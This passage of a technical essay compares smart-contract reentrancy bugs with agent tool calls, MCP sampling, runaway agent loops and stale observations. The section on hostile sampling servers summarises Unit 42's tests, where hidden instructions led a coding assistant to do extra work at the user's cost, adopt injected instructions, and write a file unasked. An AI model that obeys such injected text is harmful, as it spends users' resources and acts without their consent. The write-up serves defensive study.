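     if caller is in busy: reject
     add caller to busy
     ... check the list, request tokens, wait, update the list ...
     however this ends: remove caller from busy
```

The last line has to run even after a crash. Internet Computer's *Inter-canister calls* explains that after a response handler crashes, the platform runs a separate cleanup step and keeps the changes that step makes. In Rust, the lock can be an object that releases itself when the function ends for any reason. In Motoko, the programmer puts the release in a `finally` block. Cleanup code can crash too, so the guide advises keeping it short.

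A per-caller lock stops the double mint only if both calls come from the same caller. If different callers could claim the same deposit, the lock has to apply to the deposit instead.

Automatic release is also weak because it opens the lock without repairing the records. Suppose A2 crashes after the ledger mints the token but before A2 adds the deposit to the list. The cleanup step lets the depositor call again, and because the list still has no entry for the deposit, the next call mints a second token. Keeping the lock shut would at least have prevented the second token.

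For this reason, *Inter-canister calls* recommends keeping a journal. Before the request, the contract records what it is about to do, in enough detail to identify the transfer later. After the response, it records the result. An entry with no result works as a lock, because the contract must not start the task again until the outcome has been determined, either by querying the ledger or by having a person investigate. The journal makes recovery possible where rollback is unavailable, but someone still has to write the recovery code.

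### Ten of fifteen contracts

Marić and colleagues report that reviews of 15 Internet Computer contracts by expert programmers found reentrancy bugs of medium or high severity in 10 of them. The bugs could have caused tens of millions of dollars in damage, but the reviewed versions were not yet in production.

The 15 were among the platform's most critical contracts, not a random sample. Such contracts probably make more external calls than most, which would raise the rate, but their programmers' experience should lower it. Without a similar review of Ethereum contracts, it is also unclear how many of the bugs are due to the messaging model.

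All but one of the paper's authors worked for DFINITY, the foundation that develops the Internet Computer. The exception, Roman Kashitsyn, co-wrote *Decentralized and Stateful Serverless Computing on the Internet Computer Blockchain* (Arutyunyan, Berestovskyy and colleagues, 2023) as a DFINITY author. DFINITY has little reason to exaggerate the bugs on its own platform, but the paper also offers remedies that look more valuable if the bugs are common.

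Work on TON, an unrelated blockchain that also uses messages, suggests the same but gives no comparable rate. *BugMagnifier* (2025) describes half-updated states on TON that are visible to later messages, and *From Paradigm Shift to Audit Rift* (2025) tells auditors that delayed updates and race conditions are more common in asynchronous systems.

### Checking every order with TLA+

Ordinary tests tend to miss these bugs because they usually try only one order of events. Two calls with two handlers each can interleave in 6 ways, three such calls in 90, and four in 2,520. Real functions often have more than two handlers, which allows even more interleavings.

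TLA+ is a language for describing a system as a set of states and the steps between them. Its model checker tries every order of steps within limits the user sets. If an order breaks an invariant, the checker prints the steps that led to the violation. For the simplified minter, the invariant would be that tokens never exceed bitcoin, and A1, B1, A2, B2 would be a counterexample.

The result applies only to the model of the minter. According to DFINITY's *Formal verification*, that model allowed at most two simultaneous calls to the function that credits deposits. Two calls are enough to expose the double mint, but the check would miss a bug that needed three. DFINITY considered such bugs very unlikely and accepted the limit because it kept the check fully automatic.

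The code can also change after the check. A couple of weeks after Marić's team had fixed the minter and verified the model, a programmer accidentally reintroduced a variant of the bug while adding a feature. A manual security review caught it at the last minute. Marić later built a tool for the platform's governance contracts that records their state before and after each step during tests and checks that the model allows the change. It can detect when the code no longer matches the model, but only in situations the tests cover, and Marić describes it as a best-effort check.

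### An agent waiting for a tool

An agent that has sent a tool call is in much the same position as the minter after A1. It has made a request and will continue when the result arrives, but the rest of the world does not pause in the meantime, and no rollback protects the agent. After a timeout, it may also be unable to tell whether the tool acted. BlockKing, which requested a number from a web service and continued later, is close to an agent with one tool.

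A second run can also start during the wait. *Double texting*, from the agent-software company LangChain, deals with users who send another message before the agent has finished with the first. Suppose the user who wanted a call with Dana repeats the request. Both runs may then find 2:00 free on Thursday's calendar and each create an event. The duplicate event arises in the same way as the double mint, with a calendar in place of the list, and again without a callback.

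When a second message arrives during a run, LangChain lets developers reject the message, queue it, or stop the first run and either keep or discard its progress. Rejecting the message serves the same purpose as a per-caller lock. Stopping the first run can interrupt a tool call, leaving it unclear whether the call took effect, as with the Internet Computer's unknown outcome.

The minter's code is fixed, so a programmer can list its handlers and know what A2 will do with each possible response. This makes model checking practical. An agent differs because a language model chooses its next step and may choose differently on another run.

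The other difference is that each of the minter's handlers is atomic. No other handler can change the list between A1's check and its request, and if A1 crashes during that step, its changes are rolled back. An agent has no such protected step, since the calendar can change while the model is generating its tool call.

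## Tools that call back into the model

There are three ways an agent's task can start again before it has finished. In a nested call, a tool runs the model before returning its result. An interleaved event is a new message, such as a user's second request for a call with Dana, that starts work while the task is still open. In a repeat after a restore, the software returns an interrupted task to an earlier saved state and repeats steps that have already taken effect.

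The three cases differ in what happens to the earlier run. In a nested call, it waits for the inner run to return, as in The DAO theft. With an interleaved event, both runs continue and either may finish first, as with calls A and B to the minter. After a restore, the earlier run is gone and only its effects remain. If the software crashes after the calendar service creates the event but before the confirmation reaches the saved history, the restored agent has no record of the event and may create another. On Ethereum, rollback prevents this.

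### Matching a contract's parts to an agent's

The withdrawal example has a counterpart in an agent for most of its parts, but not all.

| In the withdrawal example | In an agent | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Caller: `withdrawAll`, paused at line 4 | The task and the software that runs its loop | Partial, because no model computation is paused |
| Callee: the depositor's contract | The tool and the server that provides it | Good |
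| External call: the payment | The tool call | Good, but no transaction encloses it |
| Callback: the second call to `withdrawAll` | The tool's request for a run of the model | Good for nested calls, absent from the other two kinds |
| Shared state: the credits and the balance | The conversation history, saved memory and outside services | **No clean counterpart** |
| Invariant: the credits add up to the balance | Something like "one event for each call the user wanted" | **No clean counterpart** |

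A programmer can list every line that reads or writes a contract's records, but can't do the same for an agent. The model receives the whole history at every step, and the code doesn't show which part of it a decision depended on.

The contract's invariant is a sum that a program can check. To check the calendar task, a program would need to know how many calls with Dana the user wanted, and that information is only in the wording of the user's messages. If the user writes "please set up a call with Dana" twice, the second message could be an impatient repeat or a request for another call.

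### Sampling in MCP

Since November 2024, MCP has supported nested calls through a feature called sampling. It lets a server use the language model of the application calling it, so the server's operator doesn't need an account with a model provider. The server sends its prompt to the client, the part of the application that manages connections to servers, and the client returns the model's response.

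Unit 42, the threat research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives the example of a tool that summarises files. The server reads the file, uses sampling to send the text to the client with a request for three key points, and returns what the model writes. Without sampling, the server would need its own summarising algorithm.

Until July 2026, the messages went in the following order. Steps 2 to 7 come from Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2025).

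1. The agent's model requests a tool, and the client sends the call to the server.
2. The server starts the tool, finds that it needs a model, and sends a sampling request to the client.
3. The client shows the request to the user, who can approve, edit or refuse it.
4. The client sends the approved request to the model.
5. The model returns its response.
6. The client shows the response to the user for approval.
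7. The client sends the approved response to the server.
8. The server finishes the tool and returns its result, and the agent's loop continues.

The tool call from step 1 is still open in step 5, so the model runs again before the tool has returned. Applications can skip steps 3 and 6, which are only recommended.

If a person reviews the sampling request, the outer call stays open until they respond, and Model Context Protocol's *Require Server requests to be associated with a Client request* (2026) warns that this wait may have no limit. Colleagues can keep editing the calendar in the meantime, whereas on Ethereum no other transaction can run during a callback.

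The same proposal describes nesting inside client calls as the purpose of such requests. Its GitHub search for servers that sent them outside any client call found only one, a contrived example belonging to one of the proposal's authors.

The model in step 5 does not automatically receive the agent's conversation. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026), each sampling request carries its own list of messages, and the client adds nothing to it by default. A server can ask the client to include more context, but the client may ignore this option, which is being phased out.

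### An agent loop inside a tool call

At first, the model could only answer a sampling request with content such as text or an image. Chafik (2025), in *Sampling With Tools*, pointed out that servers had to imitate tool calling with elaborate prompts and then parse the tool calls from the model's text. Chafik proposed that servers send tool definitions with the request, and the idea was adopted in the protocol's 25 November 2025 version.

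If the model responds with a tool call, the client passes it to the server. The server runs the tool, then sends a new sampling request containing the earlier messages and the result. This repeats until the model responds without a tool call. The server is therefore running a complete agent loop inside one tool call of the user's agent, and the user pays for the model. The specification advises both sides to cap the number of rounds, since the loop might otherwise never end.

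Each tool call in the inner conversation must receive its result before any other message. This keeps the messages in order, but the inner loop can still change something the outer task depends on. The tools may also be new to the client, because a server can define tools for a single sampling request without listing them among those it normally offers.

Chafik postponed a possible extension that would let the client run other servers' tools during sampling. With that extension, a user who approved an email tool by mistake could expose private messages to the server that sent the sampling request.

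### An accidental double booking

Suppose the calendar server also offers a tool that prepares for a call by reading recent messages from the other person and drafting an agenda. The tool uses sampling, and its author included an instruction to make sure the call is in the calendar.

The user's agent lists Thursday's meetings, finds 2:00 free, and calls the preparation tool before booking. In the inner loop, the model reads a message from Dana suggesting Thursday afternoon, checks the calendar, finds 2:00 free, and creates an event. The tool returns the agenda without mentioning the event. The agent's history still shows 2:00 as free, so the agent creates a second event. Thursday now has two calls with Dana at 2:00, even though both loops checked the calendar first and there was no attacker.

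*Online Detection of Effectively Callback Free Objects* applies the callback-free test only to contracts. Applying it to this agent is an extrapolation, not a published result. The run has three pieces, divided where control passes between the agent and the tool:

| Piece, in order | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, before the tool call | Thursday's meetings | nothing |
| Inner loop | Thursday's meetings | an event at 2:00 |
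| Agent, after the tool call | nothing | another event at 2:00 |

The inner loop cannot move before the agent's run, because the agent read the calendar before the inner loop changed it. It also cannot move after the run, because it read the calendar before the agent added its own event. The conflict test therefore reports a violation, as it does for The DAO theft and the double mint.

The table leaves out the conversation history. If the two loops share one, almost every nested call would fail the test, because every model call reads the history and adds to it. For example, a tool might only summarise Dana's messages and never touch the calendar. Its inner loop would still read what the agent had written before the call, and the agent would later read what the inner loop had added. The inner loop therefore could not be moved earlier or later, so the test would report a violation for a harmless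 summary. The test raised few such false alarms on Ethereum.

MCP's separate message lists avoid this problem. With separate histories, the summary correctly passes and the double booking correctly fails. But when a second user message starts another run in the same conversation, both runs normally use the same history.

The definition behind the test has the opposite weakness, because it requires only that some run without callbacks could reach the same final state. A contract's code determines which final states are possible, but a language model might carelessly book 2:00 twice without a callback, so the definition would allow a double booking caused by a callback. But if the final state included the exact wording of the conversation, hardly any two runs would match.

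A developer would have to narrow the definition before using it, for example by comparing only the calendar and assuming that the model never books a time its own records show as taken. The double booking would then fail the definition, because without the callback one loop would have finished before the other looked at the calendar.

### What a hostile server can do with sampling

The preparation tool did its damage by accident. Unit 42 tested what a malicious server could do, assuming that the client and the model were working correctly. Its researchers adapted one of Anthropic's demonstration servers to offer a tool for summarising code, and connected the server to a widely used coding assistant that they do not name. The tool produced real summaries but also added hidden instructions to its sampling requests.

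They demonstrated three kinds of abuse:

- **Resource theft.** The server gives the model extra work at the user's expense. In the test, the model also wrote a story, equivalent to about 1,000 additional words. The assistant condensed the tool's output before displaying it, so the user saw only the summary.
- **Conversation hijacking.** The server causes the model to put an instruction in its response, which then becomes part of the main conversation. The assistant followed the instruction in later turns, which in this harmless demonstration meant talking like a pirate.
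- **Covert tool invocation.** The server causes the model to use a tool that the user did not ask for. In the test, the assistant wrote a file to the user's computer, and the only sign of this in the chat was a remark within the summary.

These attacks depend on re-entry, but they are not reentrancy bugs, because none relies on an out-of-date record. The server uses its access to the model's input, so updating the agent's records before the tool call would not have prevented any of them. The hijacking also shows that separate message lists do not fully protect the main conversation, since text from the inner run can return to it in the tool's result.

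Unit 42 recommends several layers of safeguards. Before sending a request to the model, the client can use fixed templates to separate the user's content from the server's additions, remove suspicious patterns and hidden characters, and limit the length of the response according to the task. It can then check the response for unexpected tool calls and for instructions aimed at later turns, and require the user's approval before any tool runs. The client can also restrict what each server may request, deny servers access to the conversation history, and limit how often they use sampling.

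Filters that look for suspicious wording are probably the weakest of these safeguards, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction, while restrictions on access and frequency don't depend on wording. Unit 42 gives no measurements of how well any of the safeguards work, and its parent company sells products in this area. Unit 42 tried the attacks on only one assistant and acknowledges that others may show the full output or warn the user.

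### Returning instead of calling back

The 28 July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol changed the message order. The protocol's *Overview* (2026) forbids servers to initiate requests. Under the procedure in the protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, a server that needs something during a tool call now answers the call with a result marked "input required" and a list of what it needs, such as a response from the model or a decision from the user. That answer ends the request. The client gathers the input and sends the original call again, with the answers attached and a new request number.

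The guide to the protocol's official Python software, Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, condenses the change into the heading "Return, don't call back".

Roth and McCaffrey (2026), in *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, the proposal behind the change, illustrate it with a system for tracking software bugs:

1. The client calls a tool to mark bug 4522 as resolved.
2. The system's rules require a reason, so the server returns "input required" with a question for the user. The first request is over.
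3. The user chooses "Duplicate", and the client repeats the call with that answer.
4. A duplicate needs a link to the original bug. The server returns a second question, together with a string that encodes the answer "Duplicate".
5. The user gives the number 4301, and the client makes the call a third time, with the new answer and the string.
6. The server now has everything it needs and updates the bug.

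No server stores anything between the calls, so a different machine could handle each one. The server changes nothing until step 6. If it had marked the bug as resolved in step 2, it might have done so again in steps 4 and 6, because each retry runs the tool's code from the beginning.

*Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) describes the main work of moving to the new version. The old code could pause in the middle of a function and wait for an answer. The new code returns and is "re-entered from the top on the retry", so the programmer has to make it find its place again. The server no longer has a function waiting on a callback, but it has one that may run several times for a single task. In the terms used above, the new design replaces a nested call with something closer to a repeat after a restore.

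Less has changed for the agent, because by default the Python client answers the server's requests and retries the call automatically, and the calling code receives only the final result. If the server requests a response from the model, the model still runs before the agent has that result. The double booking could therefore happen under the new version too. The inner loop would create its event between retries, while the agent was still relying on its old list of meetings.

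A tool that calls back into the model resembles a smart contract making a call on the Internet Computer. The Internet Computer stores the contract's unfinished work, while an MCP server can hand its own unfinished work to the client.

### The state that the client carries

The string in steps 4 and 5 is called `requestState`. Only the server is supposed to understand it. The client must send it back unchanged and must not try to read it.

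A dishonest client could ignore those rules, so the Model Context Protocol requires servers to treat the string as if an attacker had written it. Körbächer gives the example of a tool that deletes files after asking for confirmation. If the string contains the current step and the names of the files, a client that can edit it could skip the confirmation and substitute other files. Encoding the string in an unfamiliar format would not help, because anyone can decode it.

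If the string affects permissions, access to data or the server's decisions, the server must be able to detect and reject an altered string. It can attach a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute, or use encryption that reveals tampering. The specification allows a server to omit this protection only when the worst result of tampering is a failed request.

A genuine string can still be misused if someone sends it again in another setting. The specification therefore recommends that the protected part contain three more things, which the server checks when the string comes back:

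- the identity of the user, so that nobody else can use it;
- a short expiry time;
- a description of the original request, so that the string does not work with another tool or with different arguments.

The standard server in the Python software applies this protection by default. Its strings expire after 600 seconds, and this period restarts with each round, so the limit applies to the time between rounds, not to the whole task. The identity check works only if the server can identify the user. Unless the operator supplies a shared key, the server creates its own when it starts and loses it when it stops. A retry then fails if it reaches another machine, or the same machine after a restart, and the client has to start over.

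When a tool's author declares a question through the software's standard mechanism, the server also ties the answer to the exact question the user saw. If a new release of the tool words the question differently, the server asks again instead of relying on the old answer. But if the question contains a detail that keeps changing, such as the time, the server treats it as new in every round and keeps asking until the client gives up, by default after ten rounds.

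None of these checks ensures that a string works only once. Suppose a tool redeems a gift voucher after the user confirms. The client sends the confirmation and the server redeems the voucher, but the connection breaks before the result arrives. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* requires the client to resend a lost request as a new one. The new request contains the same valid string and comes from the same user, for the same tool, within the time limit. A server that kept no record of the first request would accept the second and redeem the voucher again.

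The specification warns of this. If a string must work at most once, the server has to enforce that itself. Körbächer suggests putting a one-time identifier in the string and keeping a permanent record of used identifiers, but only for operations that need it. The server should check and update that record in one atomic step. Otherwise, two retries that arrive together could both find the identifier unused, just as calls A and B both found no entry in the minter's list.

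This gap existed before the new version. The US National Security Agency noted in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) that MCP does not itself make operations safe to repeat and that developers may overlook the problem.

### Why the protocol changed

The stated aim of multi round-trip requests was to make the protocol stateless, meaning a server can handle each request without keeping a record of earlier ones. Preventing reentrancy was not a stated aim.

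Roth and McCaffrey describe the problem with the earlier design. A popular service runs many copies of its server and spreads requests among them. One copy would send the user a question and wait, but the answer might arrive at another. The service therefore needed either a database shared by all the copies or a way to send each client back to the same copy, and both were expensive. The waiting copy also had to stay in memory, possibly for days, in case the user replied. In its release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026) called the stateless design one of the changes developers had requested most, for reliability and growth.

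The same version deprecated sampling, meaning it still works but new software should not adopt it. In *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, Van Gent (2026) argued that few applications supported sampling, that it was difficult to implement correctly, and that servers could contact model providers directly. Van Gent listed less exposure to prompt injection as an added benefit. In prompt injection, which Unit 42's attacks relied on, a model treats text in the material it reads as an instruction.

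Sampling will remain in the protocol for at least twelve months. Connections that use the November 2025 version or earlier also keep the old message order, according to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, so true nested calls still exist.

Van Gent's alternative removes the nested call, because a server with its own model doesn't need to call back into the user's model. But the client can then no longer show the user the server's prompts or limit how often the server runs a model. The calendar server could also still create an event at 2:00 while preparing the agenda, and the agent, working from its old list of meetings, would book the same time even though nothing had re-entered its task.

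## Agent loops that re-enter themselves without stopping

A nested call can also cause trouble by repeating. If a tool runs the model and the model chooses the same tool again, the task may loop until some limit stops it. Tian Pan called this problem reentrancy in an April 2026 essay, *Tool Reentrancy Is the Bug Class Your Function-Calling Layer Doesn't Know Exists*.

### A tool that leads back to itself

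Pan's example has two tools. Tool A runs the model, which chooses tool B. Tool B runs the model again to format its output, and this time the model chooses tool A, whose first call has not finished. The cycle continues until the run reaches a step limit and fails. An engineer reading the log sees 25 tool calls in a row and concludes that the model was confused, because the log does not show that each call started inside another.

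Pan distinguishes this from deliberate recursion, in which an agent gives part of its task to another agent and the chain of calls has a planned end. "Reentrancy" is a fair name for the cycle, since tool A starts again before its earlier call has finished. But Pan is mainly concerned with wasted computation. The typical symptom is a request that produces the right answer at three or four times the expected cost. Pan comes closest to the contract bug in a brief warning about re-entering a tool that has an open transaction or a half-written file.

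Pan gives no measurements to support the cost figure or the claim that such cycles are common. The opening incident is probably hypothetical, because 25 tool calls with model calls between them are unlikely to finish in the stated 400 milliseconds.

Pan proposes that the agent's software track which calls are open. Before each tool call, the software would check whether any of the open calls that led to it used the same tool with the same arguments. If so, it would return an error describing the cycle, and the model could choose something else. Pan also proposes limiting the depth of nested calls, separately from the limit on turns, and labeling each tool as safe or unsafe to re-enter.

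The proposed check looks for repeated calls, so it would miss the double booking in the calendar example. By the time the inner loop started, the agent's listing tool had already returned. The only open call was to the preparation tool, which the inner loop never called again. Pan acknowledges that the check would also miss an agent that keeps returning to the same point in its task with different tools or arguments each time.

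### Loops that only the model can end

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched real projects for infinite agentic loops, which they define as failures in which an agent can keep repeating costly steps, or steps that add to its stored data, with no effective limit. "Infinite" here means that nothing in the code guarantees an end, though the loop may still end every time someone runs it.

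The main example comes from Bisheng, a project on GitHub. One of its functions sends a conversation to a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If the response contains a web search call, the function adds the call and a reply to the conversation, then sends the longer conversation back to the model. It repeats this as long as the response lists a tool call as the reason the model stopped.

The function doesn't count rounds or check the time, so only the model's output can end the loop. If the model requests any tool other than web search, the function stops processing tool calls but stays in the outer loop and sends the same conversation again.

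A counter is enough to guarantee an end:

```
rounds = 0
repeat:
     if rounds == 10: stop with an error
     rounds = rounds + 1
     response = model(conversation)
     if response has no tool call: return response
     add the tool call and its result to the conversation
```

In two other projects, faulty output keeps the loop going. LiteRAG's planner keeps requesting a plan from the model until the text has the right format, and ignores every formatting error. A virtual assistant published by NVIDIA adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and tries again whenever the model returns an empty answer. Neither project limits the number of attempts.

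All three loops are iteration, because each model call returns before the next one starts.

### How IAL-Scan finds hidden loops

Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a program that looks for these loops in source code without running it. Searching for loop statements would miss many of them, because developers often leave the loop to a framework, a library that runs the agent for them. In LangChain's framework LangGraph, for example, a developer lists the agent's steps and which steps can follow each one. If the model step can lead to the tool step, and the tool step leads back to the model, the agent has a loop even though the developer wrote no loop statement.

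IAL-Scan, which has rules for eight frameworks, first translates each project into a common set of facts, such as its model calls, tool calls, limits and exits. It then draws a graph of which step can lead to which, including the connections the framework would make when the agent runs. For instance, it connects a model's request to the tool that would carry it out, and an agent to any other agent it uses as a tool.

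Next, it finds every group of steps in which each step can eventually lead to every other. It ignores exits at this stage because the goal is only to find steps that could repeat. It then discards groups that no agent run can reach, groups that do nothing costly, and ordinary loops such as those that read search results page by page.

IAL-Scan checks each remaining group for an effective bound. An exit does not qualify if it depends on the model's output, a tool's result or an error. A limit qualifies only if it covers the whole repeating path. For example, if one agent writes drafts and another keeps sending them back, limiting the writer to ten turns per draft does not stop the reviewer from requesting new drafts forever.

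Some limits are hard to recognise from the code alone, so the results include false alarms. A language model, GPT-5.5, checks the ambiguous cases and removes those it classifies as harmless.

### Sixty-eight failures in 47 projects

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 Python agent projects from GitHub. The code analysis found 340 possible failures in 264 projects, and GPT-5.5 narrowed these to 74. Two of the researchers then read the code for each and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. In the other six cases, the loop had a limit that IAL-Scan had not detected, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

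IAL-Scan's precision, the share of its reports that were correct, is 91.9%. The 47 affected projects are 0.7% of the 6,549 scanned, but the true share could be higher because IAL-Scan missed some failures. The researchers checked alerts from two other methods based on language models and found seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed. They ran those methods only on the 264 projects where IAL-Scan already had candidates, so they did not recheck the other 6,285. The filtering also varied between runs. When GPT-5.5 reviewed the same 340 candidates twice more, it kept 64 of the 68 confirmed failures in one run and 60 in the other, so the original run may also have discarded some real failures.

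Nobody ran the 47 projects to see how often they get stuck. How often they do depends largely on the model, since a planner that retries until the format is right will rarely loop for long if the model rarely makes formatting errors.

Most of the harm is waste, as Pan suggested. Of the 68 failures, 65 could run up model costs and tie up the model service, and 19 could exceed the model's input limit. Hou and colleagues also warn that a loop could repeat actions in outside services, but they don't count these among the impacts.

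They list "agent tool reentry" as a cause of 17 failures, but they use "reenter" for any path that leads back into a model or an agent, including an ordinary step in a LangGraph loop. Some of the 17 may therefore be loops in which each call finished before the next began.

### Gas and turn limits

Ethereum can stop endless loops without detecting them because each transaction must set a limit on the computation it may use, measured in units called gas. The documentation page *Gas and fees* gives accidental and hostile infinite loops as reasons for this rule. The limit covers the whole transaction, so a contract cannot escape it by calling other contracts or itself. If the transaction runs out of gas, it reverts but the sender still pays, as ethos.dev's *Ethereum Gas, Fuel & Fees* explains.

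Gas did not prevent the theft from The DAO, because the attacker's transactions finished within their limits.

The usual limit for an agent is a maximum number of turns, where a turn is one model response and any tool calls it makes. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, a run in the company's agent-building kit that exceeds the limit ends with an error or a fallback message written by the developer. Anthropic lets developers cap the number of turns or set a dollar budget. The budget is the closest equivalent to gas, but it is optional.

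Reaching a turn limit does not undo the agent's completed actions. The original calendar task takes three turns: one to list Thursday's meetings, one to create the event, and one to tell the user. If the developer sets the limit to two, the agent creates the event but the run ends before it tells the user. A user who then saw OpenAI's sample fallback message, "I couldn't finish within the turn limit", might repeat the request and end up with two events. On Ethereum, running out of gas at the same point would have undone the event's creation.

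Something similar seems to happen in practice. In the forum post *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a user of OpenAI's kit describes runs that reach the turn limit and return neither a final answer nor the last tool result, although some of the work appears to be complete.

LangGraph has a "recursion limit", and LangChain advises developers who reach it unexpectedly to look for a cycle. For complex agents, it suggests raising the limit, for example to 1,000. Pan objects that developers tend to raise the limit first, which lets a cycle run longer before anyone notices it. The name is also misleading, because the limit applies to iteration and not to the depth of nested calls. A reply to nirgi in *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?* explains that it counts the rounds in which LangGraph runs its steps.

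### Guards against self-triggering

A loop can also pass through an outside service. If a program's output triggers the same program again, each pass is a new run with its own turn count, so a turn limit doesn't stop the loop. Several widely used products have guards against this.

GitHub Actions runs automated jobs, called workflows, in response to events such as a change to a project's code. A workflow that tidies the code after every change would make a change of its own and could trigger itself. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* explains that, to prevent this, most events a workflow causes using the built-in credential `GITHUB_TOKEN` do not start new runs.

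The rule has exceptions for events whose purpose is to start a workflow, and for opening, updating or reopening a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. A run triggered by a pull request waits until a person approves it. The rule also does not apply if the workflow uses a different credential. For example, a developer might give a coding agent a personal access token and set it to run whenever someone comments on a bug report. If the agent replied with a comment, it would start itself again.

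Lambda, a service from Amazon's cloud division AWS, runs a customer's function whenever a chosen event occurs. A common mistake is to have the function write its results to the same message queue that triggers it. As AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* explains, each event carries a count of how many times it has triggered the function. After about 16 runs in one chain, Lambda blocks the next run and notifies the customer. This is on by default, and AWS (2026) announced in August that it had extended the protection to all its commercial regions.

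AWS Lambda can keep count of the runs in a loop only if every service in the loop passes the count on. It can track the count through several of AWS's messaging and storage services, but not through the database service DynamoDB. The first 16 or so runs also take full effect before Lambda stops the loop, so if each run emails a customer, the customer gets about 16 emails.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users attach hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points. A Stop hook runs when the model finishes responding, and it can block the agent from stopping, for example because the project's tests still fail. If the tests can never pass, the agent could continue forever. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes a flag, `stop_hook_active`, that is true when the agent is already continuing because of a Stop hook. The hook can check this flag and let the agent stop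 if it is true.

The flag records that an earlier run of the hook, now finished, kept the agent going. It resembles a reentrancy lock, but it doesn't mean that another copy of the hook is running.

Claude Code also limits hooks that ignore the flag. Stop hooks can keep the agent going for up to eight consecutive blocks, but Claude Code ignores a ninth and lets the agent stop. Any tool call by the model sets this count back to zero. Anthropic's user guide describes the cap as applying to eight blocks "without progress", so a tool call evidently counts as progress. An agent that edits a file after every block would never reach the cap, even if none of its edits helped.

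All these guards rely on a marker, such as GitHub's credential, Lambda's count or Claude Code's flag, to show where an event or continuation came from. Agents often communicate through channels that carry no such marker. If two agents answer each other's emails, each message looks like a new request, and neither agent's software can detect that its own reply caused it.

### Re-entry or repetition

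The table separates the failures that are re-entry from those that only repeat.

| Failure | Is the earlier run still open? | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Bisheng's search loop | No, each model call has returned | Plain non-termination |
| Stop hook that never lets the agent stop | No, each hook has finished | Plain non-termination |
| Pan's tool cycle | Yes, tool A is waiting for tool B | Re-entry, and non-termination if nothing limits it |
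| Workflow triggered by its own code change | Yes, if it has more to do after making the change | Re-entry while the runs overlap |
| Lambda function that writes to its own queue | Only if it is still working when the message arrives | Either |

Re-entry becomes a reentrancy bug when the second run relies on an out-of-date record. Suppose a workflow publishes version 7 of a program, changes a file in the project, and only then records that version 7 has been published. If the file change starts a second run before the first has updated the record, the second run publishes version 7 again.

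A cap of 8, 16 or 25 would not prevent this bug, because the damage occurs on the second run. GitHub's rule would prevent it if the workflow used the built-in credential, because the file change would then not start a second run. Recording the publication before changing the file would also work, for the same reason that clearing the credit before paying stops the textbook theft.

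## Acting on a stale observation when nothing has called back

An agent can act on out-of-date information even if nothing re-enters its task. If a colleague books 2:00 on Thursday just after the calendar agent has found it free, the agent's event will clash with the colleague's, even though no tool has called the model and no second run has started.

The check-to-use gap, known in security as time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU), is the interval between testing a condition and acting on it. In the classic example, a program checks that a user may open the file with a certain name, then opens it by that name. If the name has come to refer to a different file in the meantime, the program opens a file it never checked.

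A reentrancy bug also involves out-of-date information, but the information is already wrong when the program reads it. In the textbook theft, the contract had paid the attacker without recording the payment, so the inner run read the old credit. The agent's list of meetings became wrong only after the agent read it.

The contract's defences therefore don't work here. Updating its own records before an external call protects a contract, but an agent can't record a colleague's booking before the colleague makes it. A reentrancy lock on the agent wouldn't help either, because the colleague's booking doesn't go through the agent.

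Both problems can occur at once. When the preparation tool caused a double booking, the agent's list was correct until a nested run of the model made it wrong. Re-entry is one of many ways an agent's observations can go stale.

### A frozen world and a moving one

No other transaction can run during an Ethereum transaction, so other code usually needs a callback to run while a contract's records are out of date. Asynchronous contracts and agents lack this protection, so they can act on out-of-date information even without a callback.

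Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the gap between screenshot and action on ten tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer from screenshots. With Claude Opus 4.6 choosing the actions, the gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

Screens often change during that time even without an attacker. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) calls an action stale if it was valid on the screen the model saw but a later screen change made it invalid. Using recorded screen changes from 100 OSWorld tasks, the paper estimates that 17.4% of an agent's steps were stale with a large model and 17.2% with a smaller one. OSWorld's screens are fairly static, so the share could be higher in busier software.

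Most agents learn in environments that pause while they reason. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small language model on versions of the video games Frogger and Snake that paused in this way, then tested it on versions that kept moving. They measured time in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model generates. At the fastest setting, the game advanced after every 50 tokens, and the agent lost at least 97% of its reward.

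Training on games that keep moving while the model reasons raised the average reward in Snake from 0.16 to 0.56 at a setting of 200 tokens. Adding new observations to the model's input during its reasoning raised the reward further, to 0.94. At 50 tokens, adding observations raised the reward only from 0.55 to 0.60. The games are simple and the model is small, so the results are weak evidence about office work, but they suggest that agents can learn to cope with changes that happen while they reason.

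### Fifty-six vulnerable tasks and 12% of runs

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) describes itself as the first study of the check-to-use gap in language-model agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers on execution security and finds only one other devoted to the gap.

Lilienthal and Hong started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging. Each task pairs a user's request with a correct sequence of tool calls. They removed the tasks designed to test prompt injection and those with fewer than two tool calls, since one call has to check something and a later one has to rely on the result. The remaining 66 tasks make up TOCTOU-Bench.

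They then examined each correct sequence by hand and labelled a task vulnerable if one call read something and a later call assumed it had not changed. Of the 66 tasks, 56 were vulnerable. The label means that a change between the calls could cause a problem, not that one occurred.

With GPT-4o as the main model, they tested three defences:

- **Prompt rewriting** rewords the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53, and no safe task became vulnerable. Lilienthal and Hong suggest that the requests were too specific to allow many alternative plans.
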